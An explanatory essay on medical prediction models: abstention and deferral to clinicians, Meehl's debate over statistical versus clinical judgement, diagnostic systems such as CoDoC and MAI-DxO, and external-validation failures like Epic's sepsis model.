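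Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can meet the stronger guarantee exactly without assumptions about how the data arise. When the features include precise measurements such as weight or blood values, no past patient matches a new one exactly. The records therefore cannot rule out that patients exactly like the new one are exceptions, and a method that allowed for every such possibility would return sets too wide to be useful.

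Developers can instead aim for a guarantee within chosen groups, such as patients over 60 or those with diabetes. This requires setting aside enough patients from each group. At the 90% level, fewer than nine patients are too few to rule out any outcome, so every prediction set for that group includes all possible outcomes. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes work on weaker versions of the per-case guarantee, including for overlapping groups. These versions hold on average across people more like the patient, but still not for the individual patient.

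The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the sets, including those that amount to an abstention. When there are two possible outcomes, a set that contains both is never wrong. If the hospital gets sets with one outcome for 600 of 1,000 patients and sets with both for the other 400, all of the 100 misses that the guarantee allows can fall among the 600. Up to about 17% of the answers the hospital acts on could then be wrong. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) addresses this problem by using conformal prediction to obtain error guarantees for models that can reject cases.

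### Tests on medical images

CoDoC, a system from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, was an early large test of deferral in medicine. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2023. Hospitals often cannot retrain a commercial diagnostic model, so CoDoC leaves the model unchanged and uses only its confidence score for each image. It uses past cases with a known diagnosis to estimate whether the model or the clinicians were right more often at each score, then sends each new case to whichever did better at similar scores.

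Cancers are rare in screening, which makes these estimates unstable. The team fitted the British version of CoDoC to 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. With so few cancers, many different thresholds fit the past cases equally well but could perform differently on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores before comparing the model with the clinicians.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, where two readers examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. Doctors found breast cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. The records showed that the human readers had caught 67.6% of these cancers and wrongly recalled 3.9% of the women without cancer. With CoDoC deciding which scans went to the readers, the figures were 68.3% and 3.1%. The diagnostic model alone did worse than either, at 64.9% and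 6.1%. CoDoC also cut the readers' workload by 66%. The paper's abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, but the rates in its results imply about 20%.

Dvijotham and colleagues paired CoDoC with five commercial models that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. It reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of them without missing significantly more cases. For the other two, they showed that no way of deferring based on the confidence score could have produced a significant improvement. A score that is useful for diagnosis may therefore not identify the cases where a clinician would do better.

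These results came from existing records, and no clinician worked with the system during the tests. Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical settings as hypothetical. The calculation assumes that readers would judge a scan as they did originally, even if they saw only the scans CoDoC passed to them. CoDoC receives only a score, so it would not pass on an unfamiliar scan with a misleading score if the model had usually been right at that score. Later work on breast screening supports dividing the work between AI and radiologists. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Roy, Sossavi and Molière) pooled the published studies and found that using AI to sort scans consistently halved radiologists' workload without reducing detection. Using AI to replace the second reader, however, could simply move work to the doctors who settle disagreements.

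A study published in *Scientific Reports* in late 2026 tested abstention separately for each finding on a chest X-ray. According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, the model calculates the entropy of its prediction for each of four conditions. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread between "present" and "absent", and it is highest when each is 50% likely. If the entropy for a condition exceeds a set limit, the program leaves that finding to a radiologist and still answers on the others. With only two possibilities, entropy rises as confidence falls, so the limit is equivalent to a confidence threshold like Chow's.

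At an answer rate of 70%, balanced accuracy on one large American collection of X-rays rose by 0.07 to 0.09 for all four conditions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of diseased patients the model flags and the share of healthy ones it clears. The corresponding error fell by 25% to 36%. Together, these figures imply that it was still roughly 0.2 on the findings the model answered. Yesil reports that accuracy still improved when the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another.

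These gains come from comparing the model's answers on the easier 70% of findings with its answers on all of them. They don't include the radiologists' errors on the other 30%, so they correspond to the 28 errors in the 1,000-case example, not the total of 58 or 118. How much work this saves is also uncertain. If the model withholds 30% of its answers for each of four conditions independently, about 76% of X-rays will have at least one finding for a radiologist to check. The figure drops to 30% only if the uncertain findings for all four conditions fall on the same images.

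A change of equipment can leave an abstaining model with far fewer reliable answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested a model on images from inside the digestive tract. The AUROC was 0.994 on images like those in training but 0.723 on images from a different acquisition setup. The study also measured accuracy across the full range of answer rates and combined the results into a single score, where 1 is perfect. On familiar images, a single network's confidence scored 0.994 and a method that combined several networks scored 0.996. On images from the different setup, the scores were 0.779 and 0.786. Uncertainty still identified likely errors much better than chance, so abstention continued to help, but combining networks recovered very little of the lost performance.

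## The case for trusting statistical prediction over clinical judgement

Abstention improves decisions only if people do better than the model on the cases it leaves to them, and supporters of statistical prediction doubt that they usually do. Statistical prediction uses a fixed formula or model to combine the facts about a case, while in clinical judgement a person combines them in their head. The term "clinical" covers parole boards and admissions committees as well as doctors. Researchers have compared the two methods since the 1920s and have rarely found clinical judgement more accurate.

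### Meehl's comparison

The psychologist Paul Meehl framed the debate in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked which way of combining facts predicts better, and treated the choice of which facts to collect as a separate question. For example, a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, coded as a number, and a doctor can weigh test scores informally. A fair comparison required that both methods use the same facts, and that the formula's accuracy not come from chance patterns in the cases used to build it. Meehl also limited the comparison to questions with a short list of possible outcomes. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

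Meehl found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. He had scored one in the clinicians' favour, but after a correction to that study, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, as Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess took the records of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as age, crime and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. They left many cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

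In a 1941 study, Wittman used a 30-item scale to predict how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' own impressions. There were five possible outcomes, and Grove and Meehl's figures for 343 patients imply that the scale's predictions were correct about 81% of the time, against 45% for the psychiatric staff. Grove and Meehl suspect that the staff's forecasts influenced how the staff later rated the outcomes, which would have inflated the staff's measured accuracy.

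### Why formulas win

*Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment*, a 1989 article in *Science* by Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, gives reasons for trusting formulas over clinicians. A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a clinician's answer can vary with tiredness or recent experience. A fitted formula also weights each fact by how well it has predicted the outcome. Clinicians rarely find out whether their predictions were right, so they have little chance to correct the weight they give each fact.

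Dawes, Faust and Meehl returned to the subject in a 1993 book chapter, *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, which describes research that split clinicians' judgements into three parts: what a weighted sum of the facts would reproduce, random variation, and a consistent remainder that doesn't fit a weighted sum. Any skill at reading complex patterns should appear in that remainder. Only the weighted-sum part had any relation to what later happened.

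In a study of Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and then rated each slide's overall severity. The overall ratings were almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings was modestly related to survival. The pathologists had identified useful features, but their overall ratings lost most of the information in them.

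Even crude formulas can predict well, because the exact weights often matter little as long as each fact counts in the right direction. Many predictors also overlap. A student with high grades usually has high test scores, so shifting weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking of applicants. This helps explain how Burgess could compete with psychiatrists just by counting facts.

A formula can predict better than clinicians and still predict poorly. In a study of parole in Pennsylvania, the interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with released prisoners' behaviour over the next year, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three facts reached only 0.22. The follow-up covered only people whom the board had released, and Dawes and colleagues acknowledge the possible objection that the interviewers may have been good at deciding whom to keep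 in prison.

### A meta-analysis of 136 studies

William Grove and four colleagues combined the research in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, and published it in full in 2000. Grove and Meehl describe its design and main results. The team found 136 English-language studies from the 1920s onward that predicted health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of both a human judgement and a mechanical rule. These studies contained 617 comparisons. Because they measured accuracy in different ways, the team converted the results to a common scale, then took the median difference between human and mechanical accuracy within each study.

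The team counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference was large enough to matter, roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. By this standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the clinicians. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. The eight studies that favoured clinicians were not concentrated in any one profession or subject, and clinicians' training and experience made little difference. A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered 48 predictions. Recht reports that 52% favoured statistical methods, 38% showed similar results for both and 10% favoured clinicians.

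Supporters of formulas count ties between formulas and clinicians as wins for the formula, because a formula is usually cheaper. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as a supervised clerk applying a formula. Where errors have serious consequences and the price of a consultation is not the main concern, a tie is no reason to exclude the clinician.

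The meta-analysis also provides little evidence on whether clinicians or formulas are better at recognising when a case should not be decided yet. For fairness, it excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement on hard cases while the formula had to answer them all, so its evidence comes mostly from cases in which both had to answer.

These studies also do not establish how well formulas perform on unfamiliar populations. Grove and Meehl argue that a formula that beats clinicians by 20 percentage points in several places could lose 10 in a new clinic and still do better than the clinicians there. Those clinicians also learned their habits somewhere else, and often nobody has checked those habits on the local patients either. But this argument holds only if the new patients are not extremely unlike the old ones, which is in doubt for the 95-year-old in the invented hospital.

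### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for setting a formula aside. In his example, a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but an observer knows that Glotz has just broken his leg. The table has no entry for broken legs, so its prediction for this Friday remains 90%. The observer puts the chance near zero and is almost certainly right.

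This is a stronger argument for overriding the formula than a general appeal to intuition. The observer knows what a broken leg does to a person, and so needs no records of professors with broken legs. Adding broken legs to the table would not solve the problem, because Glotz may break his leg only once, and next time the obstacle could be a flood or a fire at the cinema. Nobody can list every such event in advance, let alone collect enough examples of each to estimate its effect. The formula is weakest when the decisive fact is rare and missing from its inputs, and a person who understands causes has the most to add in those cases.

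Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such facts, but he ended the book by writing that "always the actuary will have the final word". He reasoned that anyone can record how often clinicians are right when they declare a case to be different. If the formula does better on those same cases, clinicians should stop overriding it.

In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that people who are free to override a formula see too many exceptions, so their changes introduce more errors than they correct. A broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because it is easy to verify and almost rules out the trip. A prisoner's apparent remorse is harder to verify and its effect on future crime is uncertain, so it is a weaker reason to override a prediction of reoffending.

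Suppose that Glotz stays home with a broken leg on 2 Fridays out of 100 and goes to the cinema on 90% of the rest. The table predicts a visit every time and is right on about 88 Fridays. An observer who overrides it only for the broken leg is right on about 90. A second observer also overrides it on eight Fridays when Glotz has a cold or looks tired, though neither affects whether he goes. These extra overrides produce about six more errors overall, so the second observer is right on only about 84 Fridays.

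Overrides help in this example only if more than four in nine of the claimed exceptions are real. If the table were right on only 70% of ordinary Fridays, more than two in seven would be enough. People therefore have more room to improve on a weak formula than on a strong one.

Dawes and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were given a statistical rule did worse than the rule alone. Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis on a personality test. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and the experts were right less often. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen then built a similar test about baseball. They told participants that when two players were candidates for an award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Applying the rule every time would have produced 14 correct answers, and participants averaged fewer. Those who knew more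 about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often.

These results show that expertise can encourage people to override a rule too often. But Goldberg's experts worked from test profiles, so they could not have noticed anything like a broken leg. Dawes and colleagues also concede that researchers had tried the combination in only a few contexts. Experiments with modern AI systems have since added evidence on how people override predictions.

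A test at the University of Oregon used cases closer to real exceptions. Dawes had found that a cutoff based on grades and test scores would have removed 55% of the graduate applicants whom a committee went on to reject, without removing anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues they would see only applicants above the cutoff, but he secretly included applicants below it who seemed to have strengths their scores did not reflect. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission, because applicants above the cutoff had comparable strengths. The test showed that the cutoff agreed with the committee, but it could not show whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

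### When the clinician knows more

One attempt to reconcile the two sides has people supply information that the formula does not include. In 1990, Blattberg and Hoch studied business forecasts and recommended "50% model and 50% manager". The managers had inside information that the models lacked. The average of two forecasts can be more accurate than either one when they tend to be wrong on different cases.

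The main exceptions that Dawes and colleagues knew of came from medicine. In a 1989 study, an intensive-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score based on body measurements and chronic illness. The doctor had examined the patients and taken their histories, so the comparison did not follow Meehl's rule that both sides should have the same facts. Researchers later showed that a new version, APACHE-III, was better than judgements like this doctor's at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital.

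Dawes and colleagues conclude that people should use their judgement to improve the formula. Anything that clinicians consider important can become an input, even an overall impression of the patient, and researchers can then test whether it helps. This works for findings that are common enough to record and count, but not for a broken leg that nobody anticipated. Updating a formula also takes time, and a hospital that has only the older score should still listen to the doctor who examined the patient, even if comparing the two was an unfair test of judgement.

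### Does scoring by averages decide the contest?

Recht argues that Meehl's rules almost guarantee victory for the formula, because they judge each side by its average score. The argument puts everyone with identical recorded facts into one group. Let q be the share of the group who have the outcome, and p the prediction for each member. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the prediction and what happened, with 1 for the outcome and 0 for its absence. The group's average penalty is then

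q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Changing the prediction p cannot reduce q(1 − q), and the other term is zero only when p equals q, so the best prediction for every member is the group's own rate. Recht shows that under other scoring rules, too, the best prediction depends only on this rate and the rule. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" to mean that the choice of score determines the best method.

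Predicting a 23% risk for every 60-year-old in the invented hospital gives an average penalty of about 0.18. A surgeon who also knows only their ages, but predicts 40% for half of them and 6% for the rest on an uninformative hunch, gets a higher penalty of 0.21. If lung tests let the surgeon separate the third with a 60% risk from the rest with a 5% risk, the penalty falls to 0.11. A formula with the lung results could do just as well. On this account, a person can beat the best formula only by having information the formula lacks.

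But the proof concerns a perfect rule that already contains the true rates for the people it will be applied to, while a real formula estimates those rates from past cases. Recht notes that if the new outcomes are completely different, neither the clinician nor the formula can predict them well. The proof also does not establish that people do worse than a fitted formula. They did about as well in nearly half of the studies in the meta-analysis, so showing that formulas have an advantage required empirical evidence.

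Recht supports statistical rules for well-defined questions but objects to forcing every decision to fit such a question. Rules go out of date, and professionals who follow them all day may lose their expertise. A doctor or judge may also consider benefits to the individual that a rule leaves out.

Grove and Meehl answer the claim that averages are irrelevant to one person by pointing out that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still choose a revolver with one bullet over a revolver with five. This argument is persuasive when everyone agrees that survival is what matters, but it does not help when the people affected disagree with the score's definition of a good result.

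### Microsoft's diagnostic system

Diagnosis often falls outside the limits that Meehl set. A doctor starts with a complaint and chooses what to ask, and the answer may be any of thousands of diseases. Microsoft has tested its system MAI-DxO on this kind of problem, and *Science* published the study in October 2026 (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). In MAI-DxO, a language model simulates a panel of five doctors who rank possible diseases, choose tests, challenge the leading theory, limit costs and check the panel's work. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

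The earlier preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the test, which turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. Each began with a few sentences about the patient. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", had the full case file and released a finding only when asked for it. Another model compared the final diagnosis with the published one and accepted it if the treatment would stay largely the same. The team kept the 56 most recent cases out of the system's development, partly to check whether models were recalling published answers.

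In the preprint, MAI-DxO reached 80% accuracy in its standard form and 85.5% when configured for maximum accuracy, compared with 20% for the doctors. The doctors were 21 American and British generalists with a median of 12 years' experience. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that they worked without search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI.

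The version in *Science* relaxed some of these restrictions. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean site iNews24, reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, compared with 22% for doctors without references and 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of American emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%. The article also cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal.

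*Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* partly answers that objection. It compared models with 22 gastroenterologists on 67 hard cases in their own field. The best model's suggestions included a useful diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, against 45.5% for the specialists, who worked with search engines and other references but still without a team. In a comparison using emergency-room cases, an OpenAI model was correct or close in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model's lead there was much smaller than on the journal cases.

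Much of MAI-DxO's accuracy comes from its underlying language model. In the preprint, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6% without the panel and 79.9% with it, but the panel cut the estimated cost of each case from $7,850 to $2,397. Other models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average improvement was 11 percentage points. Begeek's *DxO : l’IA de Microsoft affiche des résultats prometteurs pour le diagnostic médical* (2026) also reports that results depend heavily on the underlying model and that the gains in emergencies are limited.

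The simulation removed some of the advantages a doctor has at the bedside. Nobody could see the patient walk or hear a hesitation in an answer, and the gatekeeper replied in clinical language. If someone ordered a test that was missing from the published case, the gatekeeper generated a result consistent with the rest of the file. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged only eight as possible problems, but consistent results are not always realistic, because real tests can be wrong, arrive late or contradict each other.

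The journal cases also all had a known diagnosis. They could not show how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with a minor illness, or whether it would recognise when no diagnosis was yet possible. The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients either, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has begun a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations for real patients with those of their doctors.

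## Do models fail beyond their training range?

The hypothetical hospital's training range is ages 30 to 65. The limits of the range are harder to define when a model uses many features, and whether models fail beyond them depends partly on how one defines them.

A common choice is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. With one feature, the hull is the interval between the lowest and highest values. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a chart. Suppose the hospital adds blood pressure to its model. In its records, 30-year-olds have pressures of 100 to 130, 65-year-olds have pressures of 120 to 170, and the limits rise evenly in between. A 32-year-old with a pressure of 165 is outside the hull, even though the records include patients of that age and patients with that pressure.

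By the usual definition, a model interpolates inside the convex hull of its training data and extrapolates outside it. The simplest claim about training range is that models work when they interpolate and fail when they extrapolate.

### Nearly every new case lies outside the convex hull

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that lying outside the convex hull of the training data cannot be what makes models fail, because almost every new case with hundreds of features lies outside it. A case is outside the hull exactly when some weighted sum of its features is higher than the same sum for every training case. Two features allow few very different sums, but hundreds allow so many that a new case almost always exceeds every training case on at least one.

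Balestriero and colleagues cite a 1988 theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, where each dimension stands for one feature. When d is large, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull if the number of training points is well above

2^(d/2) / d

and almost certainly falls outside if the number is well below it. The formula gives about 50 points for 20 dimensions, 670,000 for 50 and 11 trillion for 100. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives a geometric reason, which is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, for example, more than 99% of the volume is in the outermost 5% of the radius.

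Real images behave much the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took three standard image collections and converted each image into 512 numbers, in some tests with a trained neural network. They picked some of those numbers at random and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 10 numbers, 81% to 95% fell inside, depending on the collection and the conversion method. With 20 numbers, 12% to 52% did, and with 30, at most 22% did and often none.

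Neural networks label test images from these collections well, so a model does not fail just because an image lies outside the hull. The hull is therefore a bad definition of the training range. But the test images came from the same sources as the training images, so the result does not show that models cope with cases a doctor would call unfamiliar.

### Distance to the nearest example

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts that new data can fall outside the convex hull of the training data but argues that the hull was computed in the wrong space. A ship halfway from Lisbon to New York is between the two cities on a map, even though the straight line joining them passes under the Atlantic. Images have thousands of pixels, yet they may vary in only a few meaningful ways, such as the slant and thickness of a handwritten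 digit. A new digit can be between old ones in those ways and still lie outside their hull in pixel space.

Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and everyday objects. A second network compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last internal layer. Four to eight numbers were enough to preserve accuracy, and the great majority of test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images in the compressed space.

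With 16 numbers per image, only about half of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, so the hull could be compared with another measure, the distance to the nearest training image. Distance predicted errors better. Images far from any training image were more likely to be misclassified even when they fell inside the hull, and those just outside it were usually classified correctly if a training image was close by. This pattern was less consistent for the worst-performing networks.

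Having few similar cases in the training data is therefore a better sign that a case is outside the training range than being outside the hull. It also reveals gaps within the hull. If the hospital had records only for patients aged 30 to 40 and 60 to 65, a 50-year-old would be inside the hull but unlike anyone on record. Cases count as similar only if they are alike in the respects that decide the answer, and the altered surgeon riddle differed from the original in those respects.

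Density also does not reveal when the relationship between findings and outcome changes, as it did for fever and sepsis during the pandemic. A disease that emerged after the developer collected the data is also outside the training range. Its symptoms may look ordinary, and a model that chooses from a fixed list of diagnoses has no label for it.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have tested many models on patients from places or times not included in the training data, a practice called external validation. The best-known failure is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed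 it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

University of Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. Of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis. The model flagged roughly 22 of these, missed 44 and raised false alarms on another 158.

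Epic's sepsis model also fell short outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65. In a network of nine hospitals, the scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's range. The two lowest scores came from the hospitals where sepsis was most common.

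The model probably failed in part because the three health systems in its training data did not represent the hospitals that bought it, but Epic and the Michigan team had also measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria and considered when the sepsis began. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that, according to one of the study's researchers, Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition. A model can be less accurate under a stricter definition even when the patients are similar to those in its training data.

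Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by repeating the doctor's suspicion, too late for the warning to be much use. Data from more hospitals would not have fixed this design fault.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different method that combines many decision trees. Each hospital could also adjust the model to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, while the old version, run silently on the same patients, ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

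All four systems used the same definition of sepsis, so the wide range of the old version's scores must reflect differences between the hospitals and their patients. Two possible reasons are poor coverage and that some patients are harder for any model to predict. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. At Michigan, where the new version did worst, only 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% and 72% at the two systems where it did best. The new version's scores still varied after every system had supplied local data, which suggests that some of the gap exists because sepsis is harder to predict at some hospitals.

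Local data may still have helped, since the new version's scores varied less than the old version's. The study cannot show how much it helped, because no system ran the new version without adjusting it.

Even with a good AUROC, the same score also meant very different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could wait until 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. At the thresholds that caught 60%, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Hospitals would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours.

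How researchers count predictions can affect a model's measured performance as much as where they test it. The new version produces a score every 15 minutes, so a study can judge each patient once or every score separately. Many studies judge each patient once, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. For the same model at the same Emory hospitals, Wong and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.90 by that method, but 0.76 when they judged every score by whether sepsis developed later in the stay.

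### Models that held up elsewhere

The sepsis model was only one of Epic's products. Patel and colleagues compared the company's own figures for five models with the results of external tests.

| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Average in external tests | Range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
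| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

All five models did worse on average in external tests than Epic had reported, but the score of the deterioration model, which estimates the risk that a patient will die or need intensive care, hardly fell. The readmission model scored 0.69 at a Swiss hospital, close to its American average, but 0.51 among American patients receiving antibiotics by drip at home. Its score thus fell less in another country than in an unusual group of patients. However, patients within a narrow group tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank even for a model trained on that group.

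The deterioration model was also tested on COVID-19, a disease absent from its training data. In an early study at Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 for both patients with COVID-19 and other patients. It was 0.79 in a second group of COVID-19 patients there, but only 0.63 in a study of 500 patients elsewhere. Patel and colleagues advise caution about some of these results because the studies selected patients by disease. Still, the Michigan figures show that a model does not always fail on a disease missing from its training data. Falling oxygen levels and blood pressure are dangerous in many illnesses, so a model may be able to predict deterioration without information about the cause, though this would not help a model that had to identify the disease.

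Models can also perform fairly well in a new health system when researchers remove the faults that affected the first sepsis model. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, trained models on 1,858 deteriorating patients from three health systems and tested them on 622 from a fourth. The models predicted which of ten treatments each patient needed. Reviewers decided the correct answers by reading the full records, and the team excluded treatments from the inputs so that the models could not copy what doctors had already done. Most AUROCs fell between 0.7 and 0.9. The average AUROC was lowest for anticoagulants, at 0.66, but only 36 of the test patients needed them.

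### Failures inside the range

Some models fail on patients from the same source as the training data. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) photographed the same slices of prostate tissue with the stain pathologists normally use and with infrared light, which reveals more about the tissue's chemistry. They trained one network on each kind of image to detect tumours, then tested both on other patients from the same collection. The infrared network was right 76% of the time and the stained-image network 84%.

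The infrared images contained the necessary information. When the team converted them into artificial stained images and trained a network on those, accuracy rose to 83%. The original infrared network had learned a shortcut, relying mostly on the overall chemical signal and barely using the shape or texture of the tissue. Averaging each image into a single spectrum, which removed all spatial information, reduced accuracy by less than half a percentage point. More infrared images of the same kind would not necessarily have prevented this.

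A model can also cause harm within its training range if it is trained to predict the wrong outcome. Abdelqader and colleagues describe an algorithm that American health systems used to decide who should get extra care. It predicted future costs as a stand-in for future needs. Black patients had cost less than equally ill white patients, largely because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs even though it had correctly learned the relationship in its data.

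Skin-disease models are a clearer example of poor coverage. Models trained mostly on images of light skin do worse on darker skin. Abdelqader and colleagues add that the dermatologists who label the training images are also less accurate on darker skin. The obvious remedy, adding more images of darker skin, would therefore also require better labels, perhaps from biopsies. The dermatologists' lower accuracy also weakens the case for having a person take over where the model lacks data, because that person's training may have had the same gap.

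The clinical studies support a limited version of the original claim. Models often lose accuracy in new places, sometimes so much that they are of little use, but a drop in accuracy does not prove that the training data had poor coverage. Local data can help with patients whom the original data represented poorly, but a hospital needs a different model if the current one was trained to predict the wrong outcome, warns too late or relies on a shortcut.

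### Proofs of open conjectures

The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their data comes from mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers that an unreleased general-purpose model had written on 372 open problems. One paper proves the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the conjecture concerns problems in which many constraints must hold at once.

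In a unique game, each constraint links two unknowns, and choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. The unique games conjecture states that it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which nearly all the constraints can hold together from games in which almost none can. This means that a fast method for distinguishing them would also give fast methods for a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. If the conjecture is true, many optimisation problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does.

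The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors. Researchers already had well-known codes for such proofs, and she noted that the model used neither of the two she named.

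Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November. The hypothesis extends an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded VP ≠ VNP as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

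The training data could not have contained a proof that nobody had found. The results therefore refute the claim that a learned model can be right only about questions its training data already answer. They also contradict Felin and Sako's 2025 statement that AI has no mechanism for predicting well beyond its training data.

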